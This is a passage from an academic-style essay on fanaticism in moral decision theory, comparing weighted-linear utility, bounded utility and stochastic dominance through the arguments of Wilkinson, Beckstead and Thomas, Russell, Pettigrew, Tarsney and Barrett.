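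She also violates Minimal Trade-Offs, which requires a single proportional cut in probability that some prize can always make up for. For example, she will accept a cut of one part in a million for a big enough prize when she is sure of saving a billion people, but not when she is sure of saving a trillion. She would accept some cut from any starting point, but it gets smaller as she has more to lose.

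We can now work out exactly where she stops trading in Beckstead's continuum argument. She gives up saving one life for a 0.999999 probability of saving 10^10, which she values as highly as saving 9.9 billion for certain. She then trades that for a 0.999999^2 probability of saving 10^(10^10) lives, which is worth about 500 billion to her. But a 0.999999^3 probability of any prize is worth at most about 333 billion to her, so she refuses the third trade whatever it offers, with almost the whole sequence still to come. Refusing so early is an extreme case of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

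### Can the size of the stakes matter?

Wilkinson says it is incoherent to claim that additional units of moral value are worth less and less. A person with these weights can agree. She thinks saving two billion people is exactly twice as good as saving one billion, and her utilities reflect this. But when she is unsure which outcome will happen, the weight she gives each one varies.

Weighted-linear utility differs from bounded utility, even though K(1 − e^(−v/K)) is itself a bounded function of the number of lives. Someone who used that function as her utility function would make the same choices as a person with weighted-linear utility in both of the one-in-1,000 cases. But suppose she could either save a billion people for certain or toss a coin between saving 900 million and saving two billion. All three outcomes are so close to her maximum utility that the gain from another billion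 lives is practically nothing, and the slight loss in the bad case outweighs it. She would refuse the coin toss however many lives the good case saved. With weighted-linear utility, the coin toss is worth about 1.24 billion lives, so the person takes it.

The difference matters because bounded utility is hard to accept as an account of what lives are worth. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that we can always add more orphans, and that their well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Williamson's kind of theory doesn't have to deny this, which gives it an advantage over the standard way of avoiding fanaticism, even though the two approaches treat long shots similarly.

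Wilkinson's complaint about double-dipping is harder to answer. He thinks that letting the size of the payoffs matter would require a version of totalism with its own unit or zero, which he considers less simple and poorly motivated.

K is an amount of value, a million lives' worth, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. If we count lives in thousands, K becomes 1,000 and every choice stays the same. K describes how someone handles risk, much as r(p) does in Buchak's theory, so we shouldn't expect totalism to supply it. The choice of zero is more of a problem, because the weights depend on how far an outcome is from some baseline, and totalism doesn't determine where that baseline should be. The baseline matters when an outcome includes value that the choice doesn't affect.

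The remaining argument for Scale Independence is Wilkinson's sense that choices with the same structure should be judged alike. But the gambler will probably let 10 people die for nothing in the first of the one-in-1,000 choices, and 10,000 in the second. A defender of stakes-sensitivity thinks that is a good reason to want better odds in the second. I don't see how totalism favors either side, since it compares outcomes and doesn't cover how to weigh the chance of a bad one.

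Wilkinson also has a reason for taking risks that applies especially to moral choices. One person's gambles may never succeed in a lifetime, but countless people make decisions that affect how well the world goes. If they all maximise expected value, the gains and losses should average out. Suppose 10,000 donors each face the second choice, with independent gambles. If they all play safe, they save 100 million people. If they all gamble, they save ten billion on average, and the chance that every gamble fails is only about 1 in 22,000. Even the cautious person would want them all to gamble, since by her own weights the combined prospect is worth about six billion lives.

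This is a good reason for her to think about what the whole group should do before turning down odds of one in 1,000. But it gives little support to fanaticism, because even if a trillion trillion donors each took a chance of one in 10^100, they would almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would change the calculation, but then the case for the long shot depends on that further claim.

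### Keeping transitivity

Someone who wanted to keep Minimal Trade-Offs could accept every trade in Beckstead's sequence and still rank the last prospect below the first. Williamson's theory doesn't require this. It gives each prospect a single value, so if A is worth more than B and B more than C, A is worth more than C.

His *A risky challenge for intransitive preferences* gives a reason to be glad of that. As an example of the kind of trouble it describes, suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a fair lottery with three tickets will decide which you get. On one labelling, tickets 1, 2 and 3 win A, B and C. On another, they win B, C and A. Whichever ticket comes up, you prefer what the first labelling gives you, so it seems you should pay a little to have it. But both labellings give you a one-in-three chance of each prize. Wilkinson agrees with Williamson on this point, and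 cites a draft of the article in support of Stochastic Dominance, which treats the two labellings as equally good.

### Required or merely permitted

Williamson's theory allows fanatics to be rational. It permits constant weights, and a person who has them and values every life equally will follow expected value theory even when the chance of success is one in 10^100. But the theory also supports the conclusion that rationality doesn't require everyone else to share her attitude, which is enough to reject the claim that we must give up guaranteed goods for an improbable utopia.

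To condemn the fanatic as well, Williamson would have to show that everyone's weights must put a ceiling on weight times utility. It is reasonable to be careful with large stakes, but that doesn't show there must be a ceiling, because a person can be very careful without having one, as the thesis's weights illustrate. Baker finds it plausible that someone may rationally value happy days of life equally and pursue them with no aversion to risk. If he is right, there are rational fanatics.

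Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives another reason to stop at the weaker conclusion. He argues that satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality requires giving up one of three very plausible principles: a minimal dominance principle, the principle that any outcome could be better or worse, and acyclicity, which rules out circular preferences. He favours a view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes. The person with a ceiling of one million shows how hard it is to dismiss tiny probabilities everywhere. She would not give up saving two people for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. Yet if she were sure of saving a trillion people, she would refuse any prize that came with a one-in-a-million risk of saving nobody.

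A permissive answer also changes the question slightly. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as a claim about which prospect is morally better. If the answer depends on each person's attitude to risk, two donors with the same evidence and moral values could disagree about bednets and positronium research without either making a mistake. That seems acceptable when they are giving away their own money, but less so when a government has to choose on behalf of millions of people whose attitudes to risk differ. Wilkinson could insist that one prospect is morally better whatever anyone's attitude to risk, and Williamson would then need to argue that the correct moral ranking itself depends on the stakes.

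## What the answer costs

A person who refuses long shots must also refuse some very good gambles. The example of someone with a ceiling of one million lives, which does not come from Bottomley and Williamson, shows how good those gambles can be.

### Refusing good odds

Suppose she can either save 100 million people for certain or take a 99 percent chance of saving some larger number. However large that number is, the gamble is worth at most 99 million lives to her (0.99 × 1,000,000 / 0.01). She therefore saves the 100 million, even if the gamble would almost certainly save a trillion people.

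Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar problem using a fair coin, so our poor grasp of tiny probabilities can't explain it away. One coin toss gives you ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. Another gives you 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If your utility is almost at its limit after ten billion years, you will choose the first toss to avoid an extra second of misery. The person with a ceiling makes the same kind of choice when the numbers are large enough. She prefers a toss that saves either a trillion people or one person to a toss that saves either a larger number, however large, or nobody.

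She could raise her ceiling, K, but the more she is willing to risk when many lives are secure, the smaller the chances she must accept when few are. To accept a 1 percent risk when eight billion lives are secure, she needs K to be above about 81 million. That seems harmless, because she would still refuse to give up saving one person for a chance much smaller than one in 81 million. But suppose Bostrom's 10^16 future lives were secure and she would still accept a one-in-a-million risk to them for a large enough improvement. K must then be above ten billion, and she will sometimes let a person die for a one-in-ten-billion chance of a large enough gain.

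Bottomley and Williamson can reply that on every transitive alternative to fanaticism, we must refuse some trade of this kind. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, cites their article for the option of denying that a big enough prize always makes up for a slight extra risk. He accepts that an opponent of fanaticism can deny this, but thinks doing so weakens the appeal to intuition, because the refusals are strange too. Such refusals are easier to defend when 10^16 lives are secure than in the coin case.

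### Ancient Egypt

Her choices can also depend on things they don't affect. If there is no value elsewhere in the universe, a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is worth at most 0.001 lives to her. But if distant galaxies already contain a trillion lives' worth of value, and her weights depend on the total value in the universe, the same chance can be worth up to about 1,000 lives. If the gamble fails, the total is still a trillion, which gets only a millionth of the weight of an empty universe, so failure counts for much less.

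Philosophers call this sort of complaint an Egyptology objection. They first raised it against the view that a world's value depends on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, which implies that whether you should have a child may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses a similar argument against rejecting fanaticism.

Suppose someone would rather save two people for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 million. She also counts the good and bad that happened in ancient Egypt, but is uncertain of the total. Her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with a 50% chance that the total lies within two million lives of the middle. Her choice doesn't affect what happened in Egypt or tell her anything about it.

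But for any level of total value, the gamble now gives a better chance of reaching it. At the middle of the curve, for example, saving two people raises that chance by about 0.32 in a million, while the gamble raises it by about 0.47 in a million. The gamble is therefore better according to Stochastic Dominance. If she accepts that principle, she must reverse her choice because of her uncertainty about Egypt.

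Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, adds that such a person may have to make judgements she knows she would reject if she learned more. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists have studied less than Egypt. Suppose that no facts about the valley, once known, would change your ranking of the two options. While you are uncertain about them, dominance requires you to choose the gamble. Yet you know that years of excavation would lead you to conclude that the gamble was no better, whatever you found, which seems a reason to conclude that now.

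The person with a ceiling avoids this problem only because she thinks the facts about the valley matter. If she discovered that enough value had existed there, she would take the gamble.

She could instead apply her weights only to the difference she makes, so that Egypt no longer affects her choice. But then she may turn down clear improvements. Suppose a coin will determine whether a billion people live (heads) or nobody does (tails). You can switch the results and add a life, so that nobody lives on heads and a billion and one people live on tails. The chances are the same and the better result now includes one more life, so Stochastic Dominance favors the switch. But the difference you make is an even gamble between losing a billion lives and gaining a billion and one, which a cautious person will refuse.

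### Russell's objection

Separability says that adding the same background to two prospects never changes their ranking. It generalizes the seemingly obvious thought that remote facts shouldn't matter. But Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

Prospect W depends on how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. It creates two happy lives if the coin takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Prospects X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each outcome has one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

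But one extra coin can link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice W's number. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice W's number. Two copies of W create the same total, so neither pair can be better than the other.

Russell keeps Stochastic Dominance and shows that, together with the general form of Separability and some further assumptions, it implies that fanaticism is false. A version of Separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes supports fanaticism, but he asks what could justify the restricted version without also justifying the general one. He finds a similar pattern in principles about learning new information, which the Indus Valley argument relies on. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

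Wilkinson answers by restricting Separability in another way. On his version, you can ignore a background only if it is probabilistically independent of your options, as events in ancient Egypt are independent of a donation today. Russell's lotteries share coins, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to them. It still covers the Cauchy example, so the argument for fanaticism still works.

He defends the restriction by arguing that if, whatever you learned about Egypt, you would face the same two options with a constant added to every outcome, and you would always judge the same one better, then you should judge it better now. This is plausible, but he must also assume that adding a constant never changes how the options compare. Someone whose attitude to risk depends on the stakes can deny that. Wilkinson also acknowledges that his principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply almost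 every verdict of expected value theory. So the principle rules out ordinary caution as well as the refusal of extreme long shots, and anyone who thinks ordinary caution is reasonable has good reason to reject it.

Rejecting Separability doesn't remove the practical problem, because we may already be uncertain enough about the background for Stochastic Dominance to favor many long shots. We know very little, for example, about how well past humans and animals lived. Tarsney argues that, in real circumstances, any view that respects dominance must very often rank options by expected value. If the middle half of our estimates of background value spans ten billion lives, and the tails are fat enough, saving one person ranks below any project with more than roughly a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing a vast future.

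Williamson thinks we may still refuse to chase enormous value at longer odds. It is barely possible that you are carrying an undetected pathogen that could wipe out humanity, but you don't have to wear protective equipment to work every day.

### Threats

Caution protects people against a mugger's promises but not his threats. Suppose one man promises to save a trillion people if you hand over your wallet, and another threatens to kill a trillion if you don't. You give each claim one chance in a billion of being true. If you cap the value of saving lives at one million lives, the promise is worth 0.001 lives. But if you are cautious, you presumably count each life lost at least as much as the first life saved. The threat is then at least as bad as losing 1,000 lives for certain, which is its expected loss. If you give the loss ten times that weight, the threat is about as bad as losing 10,000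 lives for certain.

Some people will accept this asymmetry. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough, probably from allergies, who misses her mother's birthday party because she might give her grandfather COVID-19. Her choice seems considerate, not fanatical. But whether something is a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. Preventing extinction counts as securing an enormous gain if the baseline is extinction, and as averting an enormous loss if the baseline is survival. A rule that tells us to ignore tiny chances of enormous gains but act on tiny chances of enormous losses will therefore treat the same project differently depending on which baseline we choose.

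She could resist threats by letting the weights of losses fall too. But then she would prefer a 99 percent chance of losing any number of lives, however large, to the certain loss of 100 million. Beckstead and Thomas point out that avoiding recklessness about bad outcomes tends to require this kind of extreme risk-seeking, which they find especially implausible.

### How bad can things get?

Losses also create a more basic problem for weighted-linear utility. Suppose losses have a weight of 1. A prospect with equal chances of losing ten million lives and of no change is worth −5 million. If the better result improves from no change to saving a trillion people, the prospect's value falls to about −9 million, because the trillion lives have so little weight that the loss dominates the average. Ranking the improved prospect lower violates Stochastic Dominance.

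Choosing different weights can help only up to a point. Suppose the worst possible outcome is M lives worse than no change. To respect Stochastic Dominance, w(x) × (x + M) must never fall as x rises. Otherwise, improving one result could worsen a prospect whose other results are close to the worst possible. The weight of a prize V must therefore be at least M/(V + M) times the weight of no change. Putting this into the formula for the value of a prospect shows that, as the prize grows, a chance p of winning it must eventually be worth at least about

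pM/(1 − p).

If everyone now alive could die, M is at least eight billion. A one-in-a-million chance of a big enough prize must then be worth at least about 8,000 lives, even to a very cautious person. If there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, this figure has no limit either, and even that person is a fanatic.

Weighted-linear utility seemed better than bounded utility because it didn't require each extra life to matter less. But to avoid fanaticism without violating Stochastic Dominance, it needs a limit on how bad outcomes can be, or at least on their disutility, and this looks like the most serious cost. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of a lower limit on value, because each additional year of bad life doesn't seem less bad than the last. Williamson could restrict the theory to choices with a fixed worst outcome, but the moral choices that matter to longtermists may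 not have one.

### Hastening extinction

Caution about losses can also reverse the usual longtermist advice. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end for humanity.

A long happy future would contain 10^19 years of wonderful life, and a long miserable one would be as bad as the happy one is good. Pettigrew gives the happy future a chance of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a chance of one in ten million. He assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century and gives almost all the remaining probability to a middling future worth 10^11 wonderful years. One charity lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the other raises it by the same amount,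 and the chances of the other futures change in proportion.

The Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion wonderful years. But in Buchak's theory, with Pettigrew's numbers and r(p) = p², the fund lowers the value of the prospect by about 18 million, because the small increase in the chance of a miserable future outweighs everything else. The Quiet End Foundation raises the value by about the same amount.

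The result is even more extreme with weighted-linear utility, a ceiling of one million years and a weight of 1 for losses. This person would prefer certain extinction to the status quo, because the good futures add less than a million to the numerator while the miserable one subtracts a trillion.

The conclusion depends on guesses about the worst case. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the effects would roughly cancel out in the calculation using Buchak's theory. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermist's view of value, or consequentialism itself, and doesn't take a side. But a longtermist who adopts risk aversion to avoid Pascal's mugging can't assume her other priorities will stay the same.

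### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew considers two ways in which attitudes to risk could determine the right moral choice. In one, each person applies her own attitude to moral value. A cautious donor should then fund the Quiet End Foundation and a bolder one the Happy Future Fund, so each would pay to undo the other's work.

Alternatively, a decision might reflect the attitudes of everyone it affects, perhaps with extra weight for cautious people. Everyone would then get the same answer, but someone would have to say how to combine the attitudes, including those of people who don't exist yet.

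Wilkinson asks which option is morally better, and neither approach quite answers that question. Tarsney instead treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires us to prefer. To deny that the long shot is morally better, Williamson would need moral weights that are the same for everyone, but nothing in totalism or in our dislike of fanaticism seems to determine what K should be.

The Egyptology argument is also more troubling for a claim about what is morally better. We can tolerate a person whose caution depends on how much value exists elsewhere, but it is harder to believe that ancient history determines which of two charities it is morally better to support.

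### Tarsney and Barrett

Tarsney argues that the debate has focused too much on choices between a certainty and a tiny chance. Voting slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and spending money on reducing extinction risk does the same for humanity's chance of surviving. Giving up a definite good for such a slight change seems just as fanatical, and the person with a ceiling is often willing to do it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 percent, survival means 10^16 more lives and extinction means none. To cut the risk by a little over five in a billion, she would give up a rescue that saves one person whether or not humanity survives. Yet she refuses odds longer than about one in a million when the choice is between a certainty and a tiny chance.

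No consistent ranking can reject all such trades. Suppose you always prefer saving one more life for certain to raising the chance of any outcome by one in a billion. Imagine a lottery with a billion tickets, each of which saves a very large number of people if drawn. Now change it so that every ticket saves one more person, but one ticket also saves a billion fewer. You would consider this an improvement. Then repeat the change until each ticket has had its turn to lose a billion. Every ticket has now gained a billion lives and lost a billion, so the lottery is the same as the original, even though you considered every change an improvement.

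The permissive view that Tarsney develops further in 2026 still rules out the most thorough forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. It permits you to maximize a bounded utility function, or to have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure things.

You are not allowed to be a complete fanatic, because gambles like the St Petersburg game could lead you to make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another series you could have chosen. Williamson's theory is more permissive about fanatics but less permissive about indecision, because it gives every prospect a definite value. Tarsney acknowledges that his own view may give people too little guidance.

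Barrett thinks that we should reject fanaticism outright and that fanatics face many of the same problems as their opponents. He also argues that bounded utility is the wrong way to reject it. In his Likely Utopia case, you can either save 1,000 lives or take a 90 percent chance of creating 10^27. If the world is already close to the upper limit of utility, bounded utility may rank saving the 1,000 higher. Weighted-linear utility with a ceiling of one million does better because it values the 90 percent chance at about nine million lives.

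In a harder case of his, you are almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but there is one chance in 10^18 that you are alone. You can choose either to add 10^60 lives if the world is big or to add one life if it is small. Under bounded utility, the one life can be the better choice. The person with a ceiling correctly chooses the 10^60 lives here, but she would choose the one life if the big world already contained more than about 2 × 10^30 people.

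Barrett prefers to ignore tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, whatever would have happened anyway. This fits the intuition that we shouldn't fund research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. But Tarsney thinks we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make. Another problem is that someone who follows Barrett's rule, ignoring chances of one in a billion and treating each new version of Tarsney's lottery as the status quo, would accept every change and end up back at the start.
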